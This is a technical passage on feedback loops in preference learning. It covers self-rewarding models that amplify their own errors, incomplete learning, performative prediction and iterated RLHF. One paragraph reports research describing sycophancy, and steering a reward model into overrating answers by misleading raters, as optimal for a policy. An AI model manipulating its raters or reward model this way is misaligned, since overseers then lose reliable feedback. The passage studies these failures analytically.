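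They also prove that if every round contains a large enough share of fixed, real data, such a pair of models has a single stable point and converges to it. The plain-or-flattering learner has a similar threshold. At k = 3, the wrong fixed point disappears once slightly more than 10% of the votes come from people the system hasn't influenced. The remaining fixed point is about 3.0 at 11% and still 1.8 at 50%. A modest amount of independent feedback can therefore correct the sign, but correcting the size takes much more.

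### When a model supplies its own feedback

In the extreme case no people take part, and the model's own confidence serves as the reward. Suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, each round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1 the probabilities are simply squared. Take a model that gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right one 40% and others 10%:

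| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% |

If the first two starting figures were swapped, the right answer would reach 97% instead. The loop amplifies whichever answer starts ahead, whether or not it is right.

This makes one recent theorem look surprising. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, use this same reward and prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. By "poor", however, they mean unsure. Their measure κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the starting model's favourite answer, so a model that gives its favourites 2% of the time has κ₀ = 50. Success means that the final model gives its own favourite with probability above 1 − δ. Up to constants and logarithms, the chance of failure is at most

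1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

where n is the number of examples per round and T the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the class of models contains the ideal solution of each update. It also assumes that every favourite leads its nearest rival by at least γ in log-probability and has a probability of at least c, in every round and for every prompt.

The theorem doesn't depend on whether the favourite is correct. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". If δ is 0.05, the model in the table above counts as a success once it gives the wrong answer 97% of the time. Forgetting the starting model also improves the guarantee by at most a factor of two. The minimum confidence c applies to the starting model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the bracket is therefore at most 2/√c after one round and never falls below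 1/√c.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) checked self-generated rewards against known answers in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. One common method samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the majority. If the majority is right, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, the method rewards the mistake, and more confident mistakes get more reward because they appear in more samples. For example, if 10 of 16 samples agree on a wrong answer and 4 are right, the method rewards the 10 and withholds reward from the 4, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong.

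They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with different sources of reward and tested it on six sets of competition problems:

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Known answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of samples that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
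| Two models combined | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Majority voting raised average accuracy by 7 points, so reinforcing the model's most common answers helped on balance. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight tries fell by almost 8 points. The squaring example predicts this drop, because right answers that start in the minority die out.

The theorem and the experiments therefore don't conflict. Fu and colleagues prove that a model can become confident in the answers it ranks highest, while Tan and colleagues measure whether those answers are right. Turning the proof into a guarantee of correct answers would require assuming that the right answer already ranks highest on almost every prompt. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a wider range of self-generated rewards. These rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution,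 which helps when confidence goes with correctness and reinforces errors when it doesn't.

Some designs limit the damage. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that with majority-vote rewards and a fixed penalty, exact optimisation changes the probabilities only once. If the penalty is always measured against the starting model and β is 1, the probability of the wrong answer in the example rises from 50% to 73% and stays there. The probability of the right answer still falls from 40% to 22%.

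Loops of this kind can form without any training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which a language model looked up references before answering, including some it had written from its own earlier answers. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same response every time. Its responses began to narrow almost immediately, even with a single self-written reference.

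The best self-rewarding result in the table came from a method that Tan and colleagues designed to weaken the loop. It pools samples from two models and gives partial credit to minority answers when the pool is divided. Confident mistakes then receive less reward, because a mistake that one model makes often may be rare in the other. If both models favour the same wrong answer, the pooled vote still rewards it.

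## Can a learner with a correct model and unbiased feedback still stay wrong?

A learner can stay wrong even when the votes are honest and its model can represent the truth, because it acts on its estimate and its choices determine which votes it receives. If it concludes too early that an option is poor, it stops offering that option and gets no new votes to correct the mistake. Economists and control theorists call this incomplete learning.

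### Giving up on the better answer

Suppose a system shows one answer at a time and records a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Flattering answers get a thumbs-up 50% of the time, and the system is given this rate. Plain answers get one 73.1% of the time, but the system has to estimate this rate from the votes on them. Its estimate is (thumbs-up + 1) / (votes + 2), the Bayesian average when all rates are treated as equally likely at the start. The system shows a plain answer when this estimate is at least 50% and a flattering one otherwise.

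The system switches to flattering answers as soon as plain ones have more thumbs-down than thumbs-up. It then never switches back, because votes on flattering answers carry no information about plain ones. Let P be the chance that this ever happens. Either the first vote is a thumbs-down, or it is a thumbs-up and the balance later has to fall by one twice, each time with probability P:

P = 0.269 + 0.731 × P².

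The solution is P = 0.269 / 0.731 = 0.368 (the equation's other root, 1, doesn't apply when plain answers win more often than they lose). So the system permanently abandons the better answer in 37% of runs, and in most of those the first vote is enough to cause it. Starting the system with the equivalent of two extra thumbs-up for plain answers lowers the chance to 0.368³, or 5%.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017) trace the history of this problem in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*. Herbert Robbins pointed it out in 1952 and proposed trying every option at scheduled times. In 1974, Michael Rothschild showed that a learner can have the same problem even if it weighs the future value of information.

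In the same example, suppose the system values each later thumbs-up at 0.9 times the one before (a discount factor of 0.9), and its first two votes on plain answers are both thumbs-down. It now estimates that plain answers have a 25% approval rate, so showing another one loses 0.25 of a thumbs-up on average. At best, that trial would reveal the exact rate. Given the system's beliefs, knowing the rate would raise approval by only 0.0156 per later answer on average, because a rate above 50% now looks unlikely. All the later answers together count as much as nine answers now, so the information is worth at most 0.14, less than the 0.25 lost. The optimal decision is therefore to stop showing plain answers, and two opening thumbs-down occur in 7% of runs. A discount factor of 0.99 makes the mistake rarer but does not rule it out, because four opening thumbs-down are enough to cause it, and they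 occur in 0.5% of runs.

### When comparisons become rare

The learner in the plain-or-flattering example faces a milder version of this problem if its own policy supplies the answers. Suppose the policy samples two answers and a person picks one. If both are plain or both are flattering, the vote says nothing about θ. With the penalty weight of 0.25 used earlier and a reference policy that gives both kinds equally often, an answer is plain with probability p = σ(4θ). A pair then contains both kinds with probability 2p(1 − p), and the mean field becomes

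2p(1 − p) × (σ(1) − σ(θ)).

The new factor is always positive, so the arrows keep their directions and θ = 1 is still the only fixed point. But the factor can be tiny:

| θ | Share of plain answers | Pairs with both kinds | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 1.8% | 1 in 28 | 0.016 |
| −2 | 0.03% | 1 in 1,500 | 0.0004 |
| −3 | 0.0006% | 1 in 81,000 | 0.000008 |

With a step size of 0.01, the average path from −2 to 0 takes about 65,000 pairs, compared with 480 if every pair contained both kinds. From −3 it takes about 3 million. Learning is far slower if the step size shrinks over time. If it is 1/n after n pairs, the steps on the path from −2 must add up to about 650, which takes roughly e^650 pairs. The estimate still converges to the truth in theory, but no real system could process that many pairs.

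If the policy always gives the answer with the higher estimated reward, the factor is exactly zero except at θ = 0. Every nonzero θ is then a fixed point, though not a stable one, and the estimate stays at its value after the last informative vote.

### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of a resting point for a learner whose actions determine its data. A Berk-Nash equilibrium consists of a set of action frequencies and a belief that meet two conditions:

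- Every action in use is the best one given the belief.
- The belief puts weight only on models that fit the resulting data best, meaning those that minimise the sum, over all actions, of (frequency of the action) × KL(true outcomes ‖ predicted outcomes).

An action with frequency zero drops out of that sum, so the second condition doesn't constrain beliefs about it. In the thumbs-up example, a system that shows only flattering answers and believes that plain ones get 40% approval is in equilibrium, because flattery is the best choice given its beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict the votes it receives.

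If the model is correct, the belief in a Berk-Nash equilibrium can be wrong only about actions whose consequences the data leave open. Economists call the case where some are left open a self-confirming equilibrium. Berk-Nash equilibrium also covers models that can't represent the truth, which cause other errors. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but some of these equilibria are not the limit of optimal behaviour from any reasonable starting belief.

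Whether behaviour converges at all is a separate question, which Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, answer for learners with finitely many actions. They follow the frequency f of each action so far, which changes by

new f = f + 1/(t + 1) × (latest action − f),

where the latest action counts as 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. This is stochastic approximation with steps of 1/(t + 1). The difficulty is that the next action depends on the learner's belief, which the formula doesn't contain. Esponda and colleagues prove that the belief eventually concentrates on models that come close to the best possible fit given the frequencies so far, whether or not those frequencies settle down. The frequencies therefore determine the next action, approximately, except when the belief makes two actions equally good. To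 allow for such ties, they use a differential inclusion, an equation that permits a set of directions at each point:

df/dt ∈ (mixtures of actions that are optimal under best-fitting beliefs) − f.

In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. The outcome is 1 with probability 3/4 after A and 1/4 after B, but the agent thinks the action makes no difference. The agent is rewarded for choosing A when the outcome is 0 and for choosing B when it is 1. If f is the share of past choices that were A, the probability of a 1 that best fits the data is 1/4 + f/2. When f is above one half, the agent thinks a 1 is more likely and chooses B, which lowers f. When f is below one half, the agent chooses A, which raises it. The agent keeps switching between the actions forever, but f converges to one half.

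As in ordinary stochastic approximation, if an equilibrium attracts every solution, the frequencies converge to it with probability one. They also have zero probability of converging to an equilibrium that repels nearby solutions. If the unknown is a single number between 0 and 1, the belief always converges under mild conditions, but with three or more actions the frequencies can cycle forever.

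These results do not settle the thumbs-up example. Let f be the share of plain answers. At any fixed f above zero, the system learns the true approval rate from the votes, so it prefers plain answers and f rises towards 1. At f = 0, no votes constrain the belief about plain answers, so f may rise or stay at 0. Under Esponda and colleagues' definitions, f = 0 is therefore an equilibrium that is neither attracting nor repelling. The system has a 37% chance of ending there because a few early votes can fix its belief permanently, even though they make up a vanishing share of the history.

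### A learner that never stops adjusting

A learner with two options can stop trying one of them completely, whereas a learner that sets a continuous value, such as a price, usually changes it a little after each observation. Each change is a small experiment, but even many of these experiments may not reveal the truth.

A learner with a correct model and unbiased feedback can stay wrong. In 1982, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed this for a controller that repeatedly refits its model by least squares and then uses the input the fit recommends. The input can move to the edge of its permitted range and stay there. Their example disproved T. W. Anderson and John Taylor's conjecture, based on simulations in 1976, that the controller's estimates would converge to the true values. Arnoud den Boer and Bert Zwart later found a similar failure in pricing. Keskin and Zeevi showed that the failure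 can also occur away from the edges. In their model, the estimate has a positive probability of converging to a wrong value at which the recommended input is uninformative. For instance, if the outcome is θ × x plus noise and the estimate recommends x = 0, the outcomes no longer depend on θ.

A stronger result appeared in December 2026. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study the regression

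y = α + βx + noise,

in which the learner chooses x within a fixed range. The noise is normal, the model is correct, and the learner updates a normal prior over α and β by Bayes' rule. In their leading example, a company spends x on advertising, observes sales y and bears a cost of x²/2. Its best choice is x = β, so a short-sighted company spends its current estimate of β.

A company that always spends the same amount x on advertising can learn only the sum α + βx from its sales. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the company believes that its baseline sales are 26 and the return on advertising is 8. It then spends 8 and expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90. True average sales are 10 + 80 = 90, so nothing surprises the company. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and there is one for every estimated return b within the permitted range of spending, with an estimated baseline of 10 + 10b − b². The mistake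 costs little, since the company earns 58 on average and could average at most 60.

To separate α from β, the company has to vary x. Let D be the gap between its next choice and the average of its past choices, and let V be the precision of its belief about β (1 divided by the variance). After a long history, each observation has approximately these effects:

- V rises by D².
- The estimate of β changes by (D/V) × (actual sales − expected sales).

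The company learns α and β exactly if and only if V grows without limit. But its next choice follows its estimate, so near an equilibrium the gap changes according to

new D ≈ (1 + γ × noise / V) × D,

where γ measures how strongly the choice responds to the estimate. Here γ is 1. If V is 4 and the noise is +1 and then −1, the gap is multiplied by 1.25 and then by 0.75, which leaves 94% of it. Equal shocks in opposite directions therefore shrink the gap, although the multiplier is 1 on average. A smaller gap yields less information, so the belief changes less and the next gap tends to be smaller still.

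This shrinkage weakens as V grows, so it isn't obvious that V stays finite. The main part of the proof shows that it does.

### The transversality condition

The argument requires γ to be different from zero. To state this for any decision rule, let h(a, b) be the choice the learner would make if it were certain that α = a and β = b, and let h_a and h_b be the slopes of h in each direction. The transversality condition is

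h_b ≠ h × h_a.

If the learner raises its estimate of β by a small amount and lowers its estimate of α by h times as much, the predicted outcome at the current choice stays the same. The learner therefore can't use data from that choice to tell the new belief from the old one. The choice changes by (h_b − h × h_a) times the small amount. Transversality means that the choice responds to changes of belief that the learner can't test with its current data. In the advertising example, h equals b, so h_b is 1 and h × h_a is 0.

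Kaji and colleagues prove that complete learning has probability zero wherever the rule is smooth near certainty and satisfies this condition. For almost every such pair of true values, the estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one. The same is true where the rule keeps the choice constant, for example at a spending cap.

Responding to beliefs prevents learning because the response makes the multiplier random, and random multiplication shrinks the gap.

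In a simulation, Kaji and colleagues gave 2,000 advertisers the same prior, centred on the true values, so the advertisers differed only by chance. After 5,000 periods, their estimates had almost stopped changing and lay along the curve of equilibria. Of the advertisers, 56% overestimated their baseline and underestimated the return on advertising, and 44% did the opposite.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. Because the model is correct, V also correctly measures the learner's remaining uncertainty. If the true values are drawn from the learner's prior, then given all the data, the true β is normally distributed around the final estimate with variance 1/V, so on average the learner is uncertain rather than overconfident.

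A learner whose prior is far from the truth can do worse. A second theorem shows that if the prior is concentrated enough near a wrong equilibrium, the learner's belief stays near it with probability as close to one as desired, even though the prior never ruled out the truth.

### Exceptions

A learner that always chooses x so that the predicted outcome equals a target y* follows the rule h = (y* − a)/b. If its belief changes but its prediction at the current x doesn't, it keeps the same x, so transversality fails. Kaji and colleagues analyse a learner that tries to keep the outcome as close to zero as possible. If its prior is concentrated around α = 0 and β = 1, it learns the true values with probability close to one. When α = 0 and β = 1 are the true values, its belief has zero probability of staying near the wrong equilibrium with β = 2. Its adjustments still shrink to zero, but so slowly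 that the sum of their squares is infinite. Violating transversality isn't sufficient for learning, though, because a rule that ignores beliefs altogether also violates it and never learns β.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that planning ahead, which might lead a learner to experiment on purpose, doesn't help at any discount factor below one. Once the belief is fairly concentrated, a small experiment sacrifices little reward but also has little value, and that value becomes too small to sustain the variation that learning requires. Apart from some knife-edge cases, any rule with a positive probability of learning the exact values is therefore suboptimal for such a learner.

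This is compatible with the success of Thompson sampling, a method that draws a possible truth at random from the current belief and acts as if it were correct. Researchers usually judge such methods by long-run average payoff. Kaji and colleagues prove that a policy that learns the truth and comes to act on it attains the best possible average, because the payoff lost to experiments becomes negligible when averaged over unlimited time. For a learner that discounts the future, payoff lost now still matters. Incomplete learning can therefore be the best outcome by the learner's own standard, which may differ from that of the people it serves.

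In both papers, the learner gets information only from its own choices. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data or compulsory experiments could change the conclusion.

### What carries over to preference learning

The theorem applies most directly to a system with one adjustable setting and numerical ratings. Suppose x sets how warm an assistant's answers are, and average satisfaction is α + βx. The developers subtract x²/2 for lost accuracy and, after each batch of ratings, reset x to whatever now looks best. If the batch averages are roughly normally distributed, this problem has the same form as the advertising problem. The assistant will almost surely settle at a somewhat wrong level of warmth, and its forecasts of satisfaction at that level will be accurate.

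When a person compares answers at two settings, the baseline α cancels, so a wrong baseline can no longer hide a wrong β. But comparing two answers that differ in warmth by a small amount d provides only about d²/4 of information about β. Suppose the developers compare each version only with the one before it, using a single vote, and that V is 4 and γ is 1. The vote changes the estimate of β by about d/8, so the next pair differs by about d/8, and the next vote provides about 1/64 as much information. All later votes together add less than 2% of the information from the first. This mechanism is analogous to the one in the regression, but the theorem doesn't cover it. If each version gets thousands of votes, the differences between versions can grow at first.

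More importantly, the theorem does not cover policies that sample their answers at random, because Kaji and colleagues allow randomisation only between choices that are equally good for the learner. If the learner in the regression added independent random noise with variance s² to every choice, V would rise by about s² per observation without limit, and the learner would find the true values. A language model trained with a fixed KL penalty and a fixed reference policy has a similar safeguard. As long as its reward estimates stay bounded, every answer that the reference policy can give keeps at least some minimum probability. Comparisons therefore keep arriving, although the table above shows how rare they can become.

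The safeguard fails if training keeps sharpening the policy. The learner is then certain to keep receiving informative pairs only if their expected total is infinite. If the share of such pairs falls as 1/n, the expected total is infinite, but only about 14 of the first million pairs are informative. If the share falls as 1/n², the expected total never exceeds about 1.6, so the estimate can stop almost anywhere.

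A reward model can partly make up for missing votes on an answer by generalising from votes on similar answers. This can bring back an answer that the policy has stopped giving, but only if the reward model correctly identifies which answers are similar.

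## Can retraining a reward model on its policy's outputs lock in an error?

A learner whose model can represent people's true preferences can stay wrong only about what its data leave open. Most reward models can't represent them, because they give an answer the same score for everyone even though people want different things. The data then determine which errors the reward model makes. In repeated RLHF, those data come from a policy trained against the previous reward model, so an error can survive retraining if it leads to data that fit it.

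### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(φ) be the data that arise once a model φ is in use.

- φ is **performatively stable** if no other model fits D(φ) better than φ does.
- φ is **performatively optimal** if no other model φ′ fits its own data D(φ′) better than φ fits D(φ).

Retraining on the data that a stable model produces returns the same model, so the process stays there, much as behaviour does in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. An optimal model has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The two can differ, and a stable model may not exist. In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single prediction between 0 and 1. Outcomes are all 1 if the prediction is below one half, and all 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although a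 prediction of one half would be optimal.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies these definitions to RLHF, where φ is the reward model and D(φ) consists of answers from a policy optimised against it.

Both definitions concern only how well a model predicts its data. Neither requires the data to represent the people whom the system should serve.

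### Users who leave

Suppose that θ is the estimated reward gap in favour of detailed answers over brief ones. Some users want more detail and have a true gap of 1. The others want less and have a gap of −1. Dissatisfied users leave, so the share of comparisons that come from the first group is σ(sθ), where s measures how readily people leave. The detailed answer then gets a share of the votes equal to

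0.731 × σ(sθ) + 0.269 × (1 − σ(sθ)) = 0.269 + 0.462 × σ(sθ),

and the learner rests where this equals its prediction, σ(θ).

An estimate of 0 always solves this equation. Near 0, the best-fitting gap changes 0.462 × s times as much as the estimate in use. If s is above 2.16, that factor exceeds 1. The point at 0 is then unstable, and two stable points appear on either side of it:

| s | Stable estimates | Comparisons from the favoured group |
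|---|---|---|
| up to 2.16 | 0 | 50% |
| 2.5 | −0.62 and 0.62 | 82% |
| 3 | −0.82 and 0.82 | 92% |
| 5 | −0.98 and 0.98 | 99% |

Suppose s = 5 and developers refit the model completely in each round, starting from an estimate of 0.1. The next estimates are 0.23, 0.48, 0.82, 0.96 and 0.98. At 0.98, the model correctly predicts that 73% of votes will go to the detailed answer. Starting from −0.1 leads to −0.98 in the same way. The estimates move only because the mix of voters changes. Nobody changes their mind, unlike in the earlier example, where votes shifted towards the system's estimate.

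If 70% of comparisons always came from people who want more detail, the learner would settle at 0.37. Suppose instead that people leave as before, so that this group's share is 70% at θ = 0 and changes with θ. At s = 5 the stable estimates are then 0.99 and −0.96, and the boundary between their basins is at −0.31. A product that starts out terser than that can therefore drive away most of the people who want more detail. At −0.96, the group that made up 30% of users at θ = 0 supplies 98% of the comparisons.

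Performative optimality would not help here. In the evenly split version, the optimal estimates are about −1.05 and 1.05, slightly more extreme than the stable ones. A more extreme estimate drives out a few more of the people who disagree, which makes the remaining votes easier to predict.

The lock-in depends on the reward model having a single gap for all users. A model that received each user's group as an input could learn a separate gap for each group. Those gaps would be 1 and −1 whatever each group's share of users, as long as neither group disappeared.

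### Why the usual guarantee fails for RLHF

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Suppose that two deployed models differ by a distance d. Their argument has three steps:

1. The data from the two models differ by at most ε × d, where ε is the sensitivity of the data.
2. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most L × ε × d, where L measures how smoothly the loss depends on the data and the model.
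3. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere, its lowest point moves by at most (L × ε / γ) × d.

When L × ε / γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together, so retraining converges to the same model from every starting point. If the factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance between the models about a thousandfold. In the detail example, the corresponding factor near θ = 0 is 0.462 × s.

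Repeated retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). RLHF can violate at least two of them. One requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which neural reward models generally don't have. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) checked a small reward model at 81 points along a training run, and its loss curved downwards in some direction at all 81.

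The sensitivity condition is the other problem. Wolf and colleagues note that a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy optimised against it. A weaker KL penalty makes this change larger. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and the first answer's estimated reward minus the second's moves from −0.05 to 0.05. With a penalty weight of 0.25, the optimal policy's share for the first answer rises from 45% to 55%. With a weight of 0.01, it rises from 0.7% to 99.3%. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 in their experiments, though a policy trained for a finite time doesn't reach the exact optimum.

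Even when the guarantee fails, stable models exist for any finite sensitivity if the loss is well behaved, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). But finding one may be infeasible. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite a proof that the search is PPAD-hard once L × ε / γ exceeds 1. This means it is at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

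Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the developer deploy a mixture of models, drawing one at random for each user. In the toy example where retraining alternates between 1 and 0, the developer could predict one half for half of the users and slightly less than one half for the others. The outcomes then average one half, and no single prediction fits them better than the mixture. Farina and Perdomo show that any online learning algorithm whose average regret tends to zero produces a mixture that is stable in this sense, even if the data change abruptly in response to the model. Their result shows that a stable mixture exists, but not that it is right. In the detail example, −0.98 and 0.98 are already stable without mixing.

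### A policy that ignores its effect on the reward model

Gauthier and colleagues analyse repeated RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to its answers. Let π stand for the policy's parameters, J for its average reward minus the KL penalty, and φ* for the reward model after retraining on its answers. The full effect of a small change in the policy is

total gradient = ∂J/∂π + ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dπ.

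The first term is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, measures how the policy's answers change the retrained reward model and how that change affects the policy's later reward. Standard RLHF algorithms leave this term out.

One of their theorems describes where a policy can come to rest without it. Suppose that an answer has one feature, y, and that its true utility peaks at y = 3:

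U(y) = 10 × e^(−0.2 × (y − 3)²).

The reward model can only represent a straight line through zero, so it scores an answer y as w × y. The policy maximizes this score minus 0.25 × y², which stands in for the KL penalty, so its best answer is y = 2w. After each answer, the reward model receives the answer's true utility and adjusts w to reduce the error in its score.

When w reaches 1.5, the policy gives the ideal answer, y = 3. The reward model predicts a score of 4.5 for this answer, but its true utility is 10. The reward model can correct this underestimate only by making its line steeper, which pushes the policy past the ideal. The process stops when the predicted score equals the true utility, U(y) = 0.5 × y². This happens near y = 4.03, where the utility is 8.1.

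At this resting point, the reward model's scores are exactly right for every answer the policy gives. It would score the ideal answer at 6.0 instead of 10, but the policy no longer gives that answer, so retraining on the policy's outputs changes nothing.

A policy that took retraining into account would do better in this example. The reward model ends up correctly scoring whatever the policy produces, so such a policy would in effect maximise U(y) − 0.25 × y². It would choose y ≈ 2.66, where the utility is 9.8.

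The loss can be much larger when answers have many features. In the theorem, the policy's answers always stay on the line the first reward model pointed along. If that line is 60 degrees away from the ideal answer and the other numbers stay the same, the policy settles at a utility of about 2.4. One reason is that the policy always gives a single answer with no random variation, so its answers provide no evidence about other directions.

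### Correcting for the missing term

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the steering term to the reward. For a reward model trained on numerical scores, the correction for one answer is

−(predicted reward − true utility) × (squared length of the reward model's gradient).

It penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, most strongly when training on an answer would change its score the most. Since the true utility is unknown in practice, a proposed "lookahead" version compares two successive reward models and treats an answer as overrated if the latest update lowered its score.

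The exact steering term favours any answer that raises the policy's later rewards. This is harmless if raters judge every answer correctly, as in the one-feature example. But if an answer can mislead the raters or change what they want, the term rewards doing so, which is the incentive Armstrong and colleagues warn about. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overestimating it. Their approximate corrections are safer in this respect because they penalise overrating directly, but they still rely on feedback that correctly identifies which answers are overrated.

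They tested the correction with the true utility first, in a simulated task with ten features. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and it trained on the latest 50 answers. Standard RLHF moved towards the ideal at first and then drifted away, while the corrected policy ended close to it. They then varied the standard method:

- A reward model with layers of 256 units largely eliminated the problem.
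- Keeping the latest 500 answers instead of the latest one did not consistently help.
- Keeping every answer since the start let the policy approach the ideal, even with the small reward model.

Retraining locked in an error when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility and no longer had the data that would have exposed the error.

Their language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt, and the method chose one of them to train on. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the finished policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

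| Correction | Wins against standard RLHF | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The higher figure comes from a version that used the true preferences to choose among the eight answers. Standard RLHF had no access to those preferences, so part of the advantage may come from the extra information. The lookahead version is the fairer comparison, and it tied on almost half of the questions. Its win rate is 52.5% if ties count as half a win. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run.

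The simulated preferences also had little to do with truth, because they came from an untrained copy of Llama-3.2-1B that favored answers it was likely to write. TruthfulQA therefore doesn't measure how well the policies learned the preferences they received. In several of the answers that Gauthier and colleagues print, the version with true preferences avoids a false statement by declining to answer. The experiment shows that the correction can improve a policy on one test, but it doesn't show that standard RLHF had settled at a wrong equilibrium.

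### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf and colleagues studied whether repeated RLHF without any such correction cures over-optimisation, in which a policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to provide the true, or "gold", scores. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the gold model's choices had 70 or 160 million.

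Each round had three stages. The current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. A new reward model trained on the choices. The policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds per method, nearly always with eight random seeds, and compared several options for each of three design choices:

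| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The latest round only; all rounds together; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Which reward the policy maximises | The latest reward model; the mean or the minimum of all of them; one model with their averaged weights |
| Where the policy starts each round | The original fine-tuned model; the previous round's policy; a point between the previous round's starting and final policies |

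Pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the original model worked best. From round to round, the gold score rose and the gap between it and the learned reward narrowed. In the first round, policies that moved far from the original model (a KL divergence above about 200) ended with negative gold scores. By the fourth round, every method of choosing comparisons kept the gold score positive at that distance.

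Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample from all rounds, also improved greatly on a single round but didn't match full pooling. Whether the sample covered every instruction made little difference. At the smaller size, combining reward models brought no clear gain over using the latest one. At 160 million parameters, using the mean or the minimum of all reward models came close to matching pooling by the fourth round.

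The starting policy mattered most for recovery. When each round continued from the previous policy, over-optimisation in the first two rounds kept the average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the earlier optimisation, which left too little randomness in the policy's answers for further training to change them. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most strongly still did not recover.

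This failure looks more like stalled learning than a spurious fixed point. The later reward models may well have favoured better answers, but a policy that hardly ever produces an answer can't learn to give it more often. The failure also shows that the policy at the end of a round depends on the policy at the start as well as on the reward model. The basic definition of D(φ) leaves out this dependence on the starting policy.

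Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every combination of choices. Wolf and colleagues reason that a performatively stable reward model would not be over-optimised, because it would still be the best fit to the answers of the policy trained against it. In the one-feature example, however, the policy gets stuck at a utility of 8.1 when 9.8 was available, even though the gap between predicted and true scores is zero. A closing gap is therefore a good sign only if the gold score is also approaching the best that the policy could achieve, and nobody knows what that best score is in these experiments.

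Pooling has some theoretical support. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems than using the latest data alone, and can make it converge faster. The older data make each round respond less to the latest model, which prevents overshooting.

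But pooling doesn't remove a stable point. In the detail example, if the estimate stays near −0.98, comparisons from that state eventually far outnumber the early ones from a balanced population. After four rounds, the first round still makes up a quarter of the data, so an experiment that short can't show how well pooling protects in the long run.

### Strong influence on top of a steady signal

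Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more optimistic account, in which retraining finds the right ranking even when the model's influence is overwhelming. Suppose that the average outcome for an item is

a × (true quality) + b × (current prediction),

where a is positive. An example is the time people spend watching a video, which depends on its quality and on how prominently the platform displays it. Refitting by least squares, with a penalty of weight δ on large predictions, gives

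new prediction = [a × (true quality) + b × (old prediction)] / (1 + δ).

If b is between 0 and 1 + δ, the predictions converge to a / (1 + δ − b) times the true quality. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, they converge to the true quality, even though only a tenth of each outcome reflects it directly. The error shrinks by 10% per round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size. With b = 3 and no penalty, the predictions would grow without limit. Adding a penalty of δ = 6 makes them converge, and if a = 1 they converge to a quarter of the true quality, so the ranking is right but the scale is wrong.

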